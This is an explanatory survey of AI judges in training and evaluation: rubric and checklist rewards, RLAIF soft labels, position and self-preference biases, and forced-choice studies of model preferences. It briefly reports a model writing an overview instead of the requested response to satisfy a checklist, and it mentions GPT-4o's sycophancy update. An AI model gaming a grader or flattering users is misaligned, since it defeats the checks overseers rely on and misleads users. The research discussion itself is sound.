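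In the experiments, showing the AI judge the whole list and asking for one rating from 1 to 10 worked better. The best version uses the checks to guide an overall judgement instead of replacing it. Compared with training on a judge's ratings without a list, this version improved results by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench is graded with rubrics written by doctors, which may favour models trained on rubrics. GPQA-Diamond doesn't have that problem, and the gain there is smaller.

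The reference answer also explains some of the improvement. In a separate HealthBench experiment, training on plain ratings scored 23.9 per cent, which rose to 31.7 when the judge could see a reference answer. Training on checks scored 32.0 when they were written without a reference answer and 35.9 when they were written with one. Using checks instead of ratings therefore added about 8 points without a reference answer and about 4 with one.

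Viswanathan and colleagues tested checklists on everyday requests. A language model with 72 billion parameters wrote checklists for 130,000 instructions after seeing several attempts at each one and looking for ways they could fail. Each item is a yes-or-no question, but the judge scores it from 0 to 100, and the method averages 25 scores to reduce noise. If code can check an item, such as whether a certain word appears, the method also averages in the program's result. The response with the higher weighted total in each pair is labelled as chosen, and DPO is used to train a model on these pairs.

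The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct performed after training with different ways of choosing the better response.

| How the better response was chosen | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, one overall score | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork, a reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
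| Checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The second and fourth rows give the fairest test of the checklists because they use the same judge, and the checklists did better on all four benchmarks. Compared with the reward model, Skywork, checklists did better on FollowBench and InFoBench, which test whether a response meets detailed requirements, but slightly worse on Arena-Hard and much worse on AlpacaEval, which use more general requests. Checklists also take a lot of computing time. Grading all the responses took about four days on eight high-end processors.

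Later work combines checks with other kinds of feedback. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with program-checked rewards for closed ones worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in maths, which a check of the final answer would miss. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, use subject-matter experts to guide the rubrics.

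### What nobody put on the list

A response can pass every check and still be bad. Early on, Viswanathan and colleagues found that their model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, apparently because the overview satisfied the checklist. They added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the response address the request directly, contain no irrelevant material, and suit the context. This requirement is close to the kind of overall judgement that the checklist was supposed to replace.

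Writing a separate list of checks for each prompt helps. When Gunjal and colleagues used the same generic checks for every prompt, the model did worse because the checks missed what particular questions required. But faults are hard to foresee even for a particular prompt. Removing the pitfalls from the rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2 per cent, and Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model can't easily predict which mistakes another model will make. Having experts write the rubrics may not solve this either. In the earlier experiment, rubrics written by people gave a score of 34.8 per cent, about the same as rubrics a model wrote from reference answers.

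Filtering the checks can also remove those that catch unusual faults. Wang and colleagues kept only points that all the annotators of a response had raised. This protects against one person's whims, but it would also discard a valid point that only one annotator noticed, such as that the advice would damage a wool carpet.

An overall verdict can reveal a fault that nobody anticipated. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the closest thing to a warning was the testers' feeling that something was off. A thumbs down is similarly vague, but a developer can read the conversations that received one, work out what went wrong and add a check for it. Reading these conversations won't uncover faults that users enjoy or can't see, such as flattery or a false booking confirmation, so someone also has to review those with a thumbs up.

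## AI judges that make the choices

Having people compare pairs of long responses is slow and expensive, so developers often have an AI judge choose instead. The later steps of training stay the same, because reward models and DPO can use a judge's choices just as they use an annotator's. Reinforcement learning based on an AI judge's choices is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

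### From two letters to a label

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic used this method to train an assistant to be harmless. The judge's prompt contained a conversation, a written principle and two possible responses marked (A) and (B), and ended with "The answer is:". One principle asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

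The judge doesn't need to write anything, because a language model gives every possible next token a probability and the developer can read off the probabilities of the two letters. Suppose the judge gives A 42 per cent, B 18 per cent and other tokens the rest. Dividing each letter's figure by their total of 60 per cent gives 70 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B. These two numbers are a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that the judge chose A. The reward model's loss becomes

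loss = −q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln σ(−d)

where q is the judge's probability for A and d is A's score minus B's. Each update pushes the gap with a strength of q − σ(d), so the push stops when d reaches ln(q/(1 − q)), which is 0.85 for a q of 70 per cent. With a hard label, q is 1 and the push never quite stops. A soft label can thus do the work of several annotators' votes on the same pair, provided the judge is calibrated, meaning that its 70 per cent verdicts are right about 70 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues found their judge reasonably well calibrated, and soft labels worked much better than hard ones.

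The researchers also had the judge reason step by step before answering. The reasoning usually named a winner, so the probability that followed was close to 0 or 1 and no longer measured the judge's uncertainty. Limiting these probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent gave better results. A 99 per cent verdict then counts as 60 per cent, which shrinks the target gap between the two responses' scores from 4.6 to 0.41. Without this limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

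Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for an AI judge and drew one at random for each comparison, which made the reward model more robust. The judge labelled 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, and people labelled 135,296 for helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant significantly more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

The people who made the older harmlessness labels had been asked only to choose the more harmless response, which probably rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". The crowdworkers who tested the finished assistants were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one, so the assistant trained on human labels was at a disadvantage partly because the instructions had changed. With too much training, the assistant trained on AI labels added stock reassurances to its answers, such as telling the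 user that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### AI labels and human labels compared

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared human and AI labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained the same small model, PaLM 2 XS, on either human labels or labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L. People then compared each trained model's outputs with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won for summaries and helpful dialogue.

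| Test | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 71 | 73 |
| Summaries, adjusted for length | 59 | 61 |
| Helpful dialogue | 63 | 64 |
| Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length | 61 | 61 |
| Responses rated harmless | 88 | 76 |

AI and human labels worked about equally well for summaries and helpful dialogue. AI labels did better for harmlessness, where the starting model scored 64 per cent. With both kinds of labels, much of the gain on summaries came from writing longer ones. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones at 2023 prices.

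The judge agreed with human choices on 78 per cent of the pairs of summaries, while people agreed with each other on 73 to 77 per cent. This comparison slightly favours the judge, because it was tested only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident. Its best agreement with human choices was 69 per cent on helpfulness and 72 per cent on harmlessness.

Reward models trained on the AI labels also predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74 per cent compared with 79 per cent for summaries). Yet people liked the final models equally. Agreement with human labels is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful a judge's labels will be for training. The only way to find out is to train a model on them and have people assess its responses.

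### How developers use and check the labels now

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback began with pairwise preferences, then spread to evaluating finished models and to rewards based on rubrics, such as the checklists that judges apply. Melikidze et al. and Viswanathan et al. also used AI judges to label the training data in their experiments.

The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the probability that an AI judge chooses an option as a stand-in for the probability that a human would. A developer then has to know how closely the two match and how the errors affect the trained model. The review describes a 2026 method that combines plentiful but biased AI labels with a small amount of high-quality human data.

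A few human labels can correct an AI judge's estimate, but the result may be little more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. Suppose an AI judge picks a new model's answer in 60 per cent of 10,000 comparisons. People label a random 200 of these, and pick the new model's answer in 55 per cent of them, while the judge picks it in 62 per cent. Subtracting the 7-point difference from 60 gives a corrected estimate of 53 per cent. If the judge and the people disagree on a quarter of the pairs, this estimate has a margin of error of about 7 points, the same as for the 200 human labels alone. A correction that gives the judge less weight is slightly more precise, equivalent to using about 260 human labels. The other 9,800 AI labels add so little because the judge disagrees with people too often.

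### Position bias

A judge that chose only on content would change its answer from A to B whenever the two responses swapped places. Lee and colleagues presented pairs in both orders and found that PaLM 2 L picked the same position both times for 18 per cent of pairs, and PaLM 2 XS for 56 per cent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested 1,120 pairs and found that the verdict did not reverse 25 per cent of the time for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44 per cent for Qwen-3-4B-Instruct and 76 per cent for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

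The direction of the bias varies too. When PaLM 2 L stuck to a position, it was nearly always the first, while the two smaller versions nearly always stuck to the second. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model picked the second summary both times for 273 of the 329 pairs on which its verdicts showed a bias. A developer therefore can't use a published measure of a judge's bias to correct its verdicts, because the bias may differ on the developer's own task.

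The usual remedy for a judge's bias towards one position is to ask in both orders and average the results. Suppose a judge picks the first option 70 per cent of the time when two responses, A and B, are equally good. Whichever response always comes first will appear to win 70 per cent of the time, which looks like a clear preference. If the judge sees both orders, A wins 70 per cent of the time when it comes first and 30 per cent when it comes second. The average is 50 per cent, which is correct for two equally good responses.

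Averaging works less well when one response is better. We can add the bias to the Bradley–Terry model as a bonus b for the response shown first:

P(first response wins) = σ(s_first − s_second + b)

A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 70 per cent of the time has a b of 0.85, and one that does so 95 per cent of the time has a b of 2.94. The table shows how often each judge would choose A.

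| A's score minus B's | Picks first of two equals | A shown first | A shown second | Average | With no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 86% | 54% | 70% | 73% |
| 1 | 95% | 98% | 13% | 55% | 73% |

With the strongly biased judge, averaging makes a clear difference in quality look like a near tie. If the developer has the judge's probabilities and the bias is a constant bonus, averaging the log-odds instead recovers the correct 73 per cent. A developer who sees only the letters can't make this correction for a single pair.

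Swapping also doesn't remove random errors. If the judge with the 70 per cent bias answers independently each time, it will choose the same response in both orders for 42 per cent of equally good pairs, so a consistent verdict doesn't prove that one response is better. Nor does swapping correct a bias towards long or confident responses, because a response keeps its length and tone in either position.

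Order effects are more troubling when the options are people. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 language models choose between two candidates for outcomes such as a promotion, a loan or a layoff. When being chosen was good for the candidate, most models tended to pick whoever came first in the prompt. Most also picked women slightly more often than men, even though the test repeated each pair with the genders swapped. For bad outcomes such as layoffs, the models chose men and women almost equally often.

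Averaging over both orders makes the candidates' chances fairer across many decisions, but only one person can be chosen each time. If the model picks whichever candidate is listed first in both orders, it has no reliable basis for choosing between them, and an employer would need some other way to decide.

### A shared taste for machine-written text

The style of the options is harder to change than their order. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour text written by models. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each wrote a version of every text. The researchers then gave the same five models pairs of one human-written and one machine-written text, in both orders, and asked which product, paper or film they would recommend.

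The researchers also asked people to choose without knowing who wrote each text, because a preference for machine-written text might simply mean that the text was better. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the machine-written text.

| Text | Written by | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89 | 36 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 78 | 61 |
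| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 70 | 58 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66 | 29 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 60 | 49 |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 56 | 57 |

The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of text, and Laurito and colleagues call this part preliminary. The 53-point gap for GPT-4's product descriptions is so large that more raters would probably shrink it but not eliminate it. The gaps for abstracts and films are small enough that six different people might have produced a different result. The models also wrote the film summaries from just a title and a year, so the two versions may have differed in content as well as style.

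*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used the study's public data to test whether these results arose because each model recognises and favours its own writing. It compared how often a model chose its own text with how often it chose the other models' texts, allowing for some texts being chosen more often by every model and some models choosing machine-written text more often in general. The advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval −0.8 to 4.6). The test would very probably have detected an advantage of 5 points, so any such effect in these models was small. By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77 per cent of the time.

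Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a business interest in the result, but the data are public and others can repeat the calculation. The models all date from 2024 or earlier. Newer findings on whether judges favour their own responses are mixed. In a 2026 study that Żatuchin cites, 20 judges compared pairs of responses of equal quality, and eight favoured their own responses while nine favoured the other model's. Other studies he cites found that judges favoured responses from their own model family by 3 to 12 points.

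If AI judges share a bias toward machine-written prose, switching judges or taking a vote among several won't remove it. The bias matters most when a judge compares a person's writing with a model's, as in hiring or peer review. In RLAIF, both responses usually come from a model, but the judge might still favor the one that reads more like typical machine prose.

In the same data, position alone decided the outcome for a median of 40 per cent of items in the runs where Żatuchin could tell which position a model had chosen. Each of those items counts as one win for the human text and one for the machine text, which moves the average towards 50 per cent. The original figures may therefore understate some models' preference for machine-written text.

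### Side by side or one at a time

An AI judge can also score each response separately, so there is no order to choose. The developer can average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, to get a rating that falls between the points on the scale. For example, if the judge gives a 40 per cent probability to a score of 5 and 60 per cent to a score of 6, the developer can record 5.6.

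Scoring takes far fewer requests to the judge than comparing pairs when there are many responses. Scoring n responses takes n requests, while comparing every pair in both orders takes n(n − 1). For 30 responses to one prompt, that is 30 requests for scoring and 870 for comparing pairs.

AI judges seem less swayed by irrelevant features when they score responses separately than when they choose between two. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two responses each of four judges preferred. They then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, and asked again. The rewritten response won in about 35 per cent of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9 per cent of cases when the judge scored the responses separately.

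Another test used pairs of responses that both followed all the formatting instructions, with one of the same features added to one response. The judges were told to consider only whether the responses followed those instructions. When scoring the responses separately, the judges gave both the same score 85 to 93 per cent of the time. When comparing them, the judges called a tie only 2 to 7 per cent of the time, even though the prompt offered that option. Because the responses were equal on the only criterion the judges were given, a judge that picked a winner had to use something else.

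This may also explain the results of an earlier study that Rozado cites. Models choosing between equally qualified male and female job applicants picked the women more often, but they rated men and women about equally when they assessed each résumé separately.

Separate scores may be robust partly because they are coarse, though. A judge that gives most competent responses a 6 will ignore a flattering tone, but it may also ignore a small factual mistake. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that separate scores can miss subtle differences. Scoring also has order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a judge's score can depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores, so a developer may need to vary that order too.

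It is unclear whether AI judges agree with people more often when they choose between two responses or when they score each one separately. When Zheng and colleagues introduced the benchmark MT-Bench in 2023, they had GPT-4 judge in both formats, and it agreed with people about 85 per cent of the time in each, leaving out ties. Lee and colleagues tested both formats in training, with PaLM 2 XS as the judge. In one version, its pairwise choices trained a reward model. In the other, it scored each new response from 1 to 10, and the score served directly as the reward. People preferred the summaries from the second version 60 per cent of the time, or 56 per cent after adjusting for length.

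Scoring may not account for the whole difference, because the second version also had no reward model, which can become inaccurate as the language model changes. The judge, PaLM 2 XS, also chose the same position regardless of order for 56 per cent of pairs, so its pairwise labels were unusually poor. A stronger judge might have narrowed the gap or reversed it.

### Cycles and the choice of baseline

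A judge that compares responses in pairs can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that separate scores can't produce. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judges compare three models' responses to the same instructions, showing each pair in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4 to 8 per cent of instructions produced a cycle, and the rate was highest when the three models were similar in quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21 to 23 per cent, however different the models were. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were not much more consistent than chance.

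Models are commonly ranked by comparing each one with a single fixed baseline, but when preferences form a cycle, the ranking can depend on which baseline the developer chose. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60 per cent of the time. With A as the baseline, C wins 60 per cent of the time and B wins 40, so the ranking is C, A, B. With B as the baseline it is A, B, C, and with C it is B, C, A.

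When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, they found no full cycles among the models. The rankings still changed with the baseline, which can happen without a cycle. Model A might beat a weak baseline by a wider margin than model B does, but do worse than B against a strong baseline. This could not happen if fixed scores explained every choice.

To fix this, they compare every model with every other and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. For 20 models, this raised the Kendall correlation with the human votes on Chatbot Arena from 82.1 to 86.3 per cent. The judge's ranking disagreed with the human one on 13 of the 190 pairs of models, down from 17. The gain is modest and takes many more comparisons. A version with fewer comparisons places each new model by comparing it with others of similar strength, much as the sorting procedure for carpet answers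 did. On a leaderboard of 20, it needs about 5 opponents for each new model instead of 19.

Pairwise judging works better when there are few responses, they are similar in style, and the differences between them are real but too small to change a score. It also needs a judge that usually picks the same response when the order is swapped, which a developer can test on a few hundred pairs without human labels. Scoring works better when there are many responses, when style could bias the judge, or when the developer needs to know whether a response is good enough, not just better than another. To find the best of 30 responses, a developer could score them all and then compare every pair of the top four in both orders. This takes 42 requests, while comparing every pair of the 30 in both orders takes 870.

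## Using forced choices to measure what a model prefers

Besides using language models as judges, researchers can ask a model about its own preferences, for example whether it would rather receive a kayak or see global poverty fall by 10 per cent. If the model's choices fit a scale of preference scores, the scores should predict choices it hasn't made yet. Researchers disagree about whether such a scale describes something lasting in the model or mostly results from forcing the model to choose.

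### Fitting a scale to a model's choices

Much of the recent debate responds to *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact, and showed them to a model two at a time. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and put the outcomes in both orders.

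There are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about. After a random first batch, the researchers fitted scores, asked about pairs that had close scores and few comparisons so far, and fitted the scores again. They used a version of Thurstone's model that gives each outcome its own average score μ and its own amount of noise σ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

They then used the scores to predict choices they had left out of the fit. If a model answered at random, these predictions would be right about half the time.

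Across 23 models, the predictions were more accurate for more capable models. The researchers measured capability mainly by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The more capable models also chose more decisively and produced fewer cycles. For the largest models, less than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if coin tosses decided each choice. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

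Some of this coherence is easy to achieve. A list that includes both an asteroid impact and a gift of $10 contains many pairs in which one outcome is obviously better, and choices between such outcomes rarely form cycles. A small model may also answer inconsistently because it doesn't understand the descriptions well, so part of the trend may reflect better reading comprehension.

Two other results are harder to explain this way. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also predicted a model's choices from its activations while it read a single outcome, and these predictions were more accurate for larger models. The activations thus contain information related to the choices, though the experiment doesn't show that this information causes them.

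Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the wording and context of the questions affected the scores. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and put them after long software engineering logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the scores stayed highly correlated across these versions. But every version made the model pick one of two outcomes.

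Some models always answered "A", or always "B", when they had no clear preference between two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. As evidence, they show that averaging over both orders of the options made the scores better at predicting new choices. But averaging would also help if the habit were an ordinary position bias. A strong position bias can also hide a real preference.

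### Exchange rates between lives

The scores can also be used to estimate how much of one thing a model would trade for another. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

score of N lives = a × ln N + b

On this curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much to the score as going from 10 to 100. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States had the same score as one life in Japan. The ratio between the lives of Christians and atheists was similar. GPT-4o's own wellbeing also scored higher than that of a middle-class American.

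A ratio like this can come from either a strong or a weak lean. If the two countries have the same a, the number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is

N = exp((b_Japan − b_US) / a)

Suppose the noise σ is 1 for every outcome. If a is 1, a ratio of ten requires a gap of 2.3 between the scores, and the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 95 per cent of the time. If a is 0.2, the same ratio requires a gap of only 0.46, and the model would make that choice 63 per cent of the time. In the second case, it would also choose two lives over one in the same country only 54 per cent of the time. The large ratio would then mostly reflect how little the number of lives affects the model's choices.

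Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people more than another's when asked directly. They think forced choices reveal values that the model denies having. Their critics suspect that forcing the model to choose creates the ranking.

### Allowing "no preference"

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this with GPT-4o and the same set of 11 countries. They asked about every pair in both directions, using two scales. The four-point scale required the model to favour one country's people at least slightly, while the five-point scale added "No preference" in the middle.

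On a four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries had the same score. Khan and colleagues averaged these ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they reproduced the finding of unequal values but not the ratios.

A single weak leaning could produce both sets of answers, just as an annotator with a slight preference may still press a tie button. If GPT-4o had no leaning, its forced answers should split about evenly when averaged over both orders of the options. The unequal scores therefore suggest some regularity, but it may be too weak to affect the model's answer when it has another option.

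Training may also have taught GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal, whatever it does in other decisions. An employer can sincerely say that nationality doesn't matter and still favour some nationalities when hiring. The neutral answers therefore don't show whether GPT-4o would treat people equally in practice.

Khan and colleagues also tested how five models' answers to 180 survey questions changed with the format. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer often moved by more than 0.114, the typical difference between countries in the human answers.

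In another experiment, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The five models then evaluated 600 pairs of letters, 100 for each of six cultural contrasts. Rating the letters separately instead of comparing them significantly changed the average preference on three of the six contrasts. Changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach also changed it on three, as did asking for reasons before the rating, which produced the largest shifts. Khan and colleagues treat the role as irrelevant, but a coach and an employer might reasonably look for different things in a letter.

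These results are compatible with the stable scores in *Utility Engineering*, because a model's choices can be stable within one format and still change when the format does. Mazeika and colleagues always asked for one of two options, while many of Khan and colleagues' changes affected the kind of answer the model had to give.

### Stated values and concrete dilemmas

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people do. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar difference in 24 language models. For stated preferences, they asked each model to choose between abstract values from a list of 16, such as truthfulness and privacy. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which the model had to choose between two actions. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so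 "revealed" here means only that the choice was more concrete.

The researchers ranked the values from each of the two sets of answers and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They did this under three sets of rules.

| Abstract comparisons | Concrete dilemmas | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
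| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| "Equal" or "depends" allowed | Forced choice | Much higher for many models, about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| "Equal" or "depends" allowed | "Equal" or "depends" allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When models could give a neutral answer in the abstract comparisons, they did so between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. "Depends" is a sensible answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, since the question gives no details, so these answers don't all mean indifference. In the dilemmas, which do give details, some models still gave neutral answers almost every time.

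Mahajan and colleagues discarded these answers and ranked the values using only the comparisons in which the model picked a side, which heavily affects the correlations. Each value has 15 comparisons with the others. Suppose truthfulness wins one and ties 14, while privacy wins ten, loses two and ties three. Without the ties, truthfulness has won 100 per cent of its comparisons and privacy 83 per cent, so truthfulness ranks higher. If each tie counts as half a win, truthfulness has 53 per cent and privacy 77 per cent, so privacy ranks higher.

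Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise in correlation from 0.2 to 0.7 to neutral answers filtering out weak preferences. This makes sense, because forcing an answer where the model has no clear preference adds mostly noise to the ranking. But the higher correlation describes only the comparisons in which the model chose one option, so it doesn't show that Llama's choices in the dilemmas follow a complete ranking of all 16 values.

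The correlation may also have fallen to near zero because there is too little data, rather than because models act against their stated values. If a model gives neutral answers to 98 per cent of the 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 remain for ranking 16 values. Two unrelated rankings of 16 values will have a correlation above 0.26 or below −0.26 about a third of the time, so a slightly negative figure could be due to chance.

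Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation unreliable in such cases and exclude models that gave more than 99 per cent neutral answers. They discarded the neutral answers because keeping them would have produced too many ties for a full ranking, but they recommend that future work include neutrality in the statistical model. A developer could do this by adding a threshold for ties, as in the models for human annotators.

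They also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before it answered the dilemmas. For many models, including all the models in the Claude family, this moved the choices further from the stated ranking. If the ranking had determined the choices, the reminder should have brought them closer to it. The result weakens the idea of one guiding ranking but doesn't rule it out, because a list of 16 values may be too vague to settle a particular case.

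### Several orderings in one model

In its scores, *Utility Engineering* treats contradictory choices as noise around one ordering. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) instead proposes that a model's answers combine several orderings, each consistent on its own.

One study gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, which of two people should be sacrificed in a runaway-car dilemma, the more populous of two American cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model answered all 1,225 pairs in each task, with four wordings, both orders and random labels. The researchers measured how far the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity and compared the result with simulations in which every choice came from a single ordering plus noise.

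In nearly all cases, the violations were larger than noise could explain. They remained significant when the researchers analyzed each combination of wording and order separately, so mixing different prompts wasn't their only cause. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

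This test rules out a single ordering only if the noise is equally large for every item. The Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* allows the noise to vary between items. Suppose A, B and C have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, with noise standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. A then beats B 92 per cent of the time and B beats C 63 per cent, but A beats C only 74 per cent. Strong stochastic transitivity fails, even though each item has one fixed average score. A full cycle like GPT-OSS 20B's is stronger evidence against a single ordering, because even in the Thurstone model, the item with the higher average must win more than half the time.

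A mixture of consistent orderings can produce a cycle. Suppose a model uses each of three orderings a third of the time: A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Overall, it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same effect in group voting in the eighteenth century.

To find such orderings, Chawla and colleagues combined several Bradley–Terry models:

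P(i over j) = sum over k of π_k × (α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × σ(s_ik − s_jk))

Here σ is the logistic curve, π_k is the share of choices that come from ordering k, s_ik is the score of item i in that ordering, and α_k is the chance of a random pick. The table gives the effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. The maximum was five. An asterisk marks fits that converged poorly and may be unreliable.

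| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

The mixture could fit better just because it has more scores to adjust, so the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. The largest gains were on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

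The exact numbers of orderings are less certain. In simulations, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five, so values close to 5 are doubtful even where the fit converged. In eight of the 28 cases, the method found only one ordering although the models' choices also broke strong stochastic transitivity, so something other than a mixture must explain those violations. Chawla and colleagues mention that the noise may be correlated between comparisons, and their method can't distinguish correlated noise from multiple orderings.

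A second ordering may also reflect a consistent error rather than a second set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third-largest of the 50 cities in two of its orderings, but 41st in the one with the most weight. The model seems to be consistently confused about Denver rather than to have two opinions about what makes a city populous. The same kind of confusion could affect how a model reads a moral dilemma.

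Chawla and colleagues compare a language model to a parliament, but they say their orderings describe only the pattern of its choices, not the mechanism inside it. Their data also can't show whether a model keeps to one ordering during a conversation, because the model answered each comparison separately.

### Making an outcome better step by step

Someone who prefers a particular job to a particular holiday should still prefer the job if it gets better. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this idea to test the claim that models have coherent values. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. For instance, an outcome about free speech might range from a right to complain in private to full legal protection for journalists.

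People reviewed these seven-step ladders, and another model, GPT-5.5, checked whether each step was clearly better than the one below. The researchers kept 100 ladders and compared every step with each of 30 fixed outcomes. They asked the model to choose 20 times per pair, 10 times with the options in each order. A coherent model should choose each step over a given fixed outcome at least as often as it chooses the step below.

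On average, only 59.5 per cent of the ladder comparisons passed this test across 16 model configurations. The models could identify the better step, since they picked it 97 per cent of the time when comparing two steps of the same ladder directly. But a model could pick step five over step four and still choose step four more often than step five against some third outcome.

Coherence didn't clearly rise with size either. The table gives the percentage of ladder comparisons that passed for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

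| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |

Letting the model reason before answering helped all three sizes, but it lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's score from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0 per cent, slightly above the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

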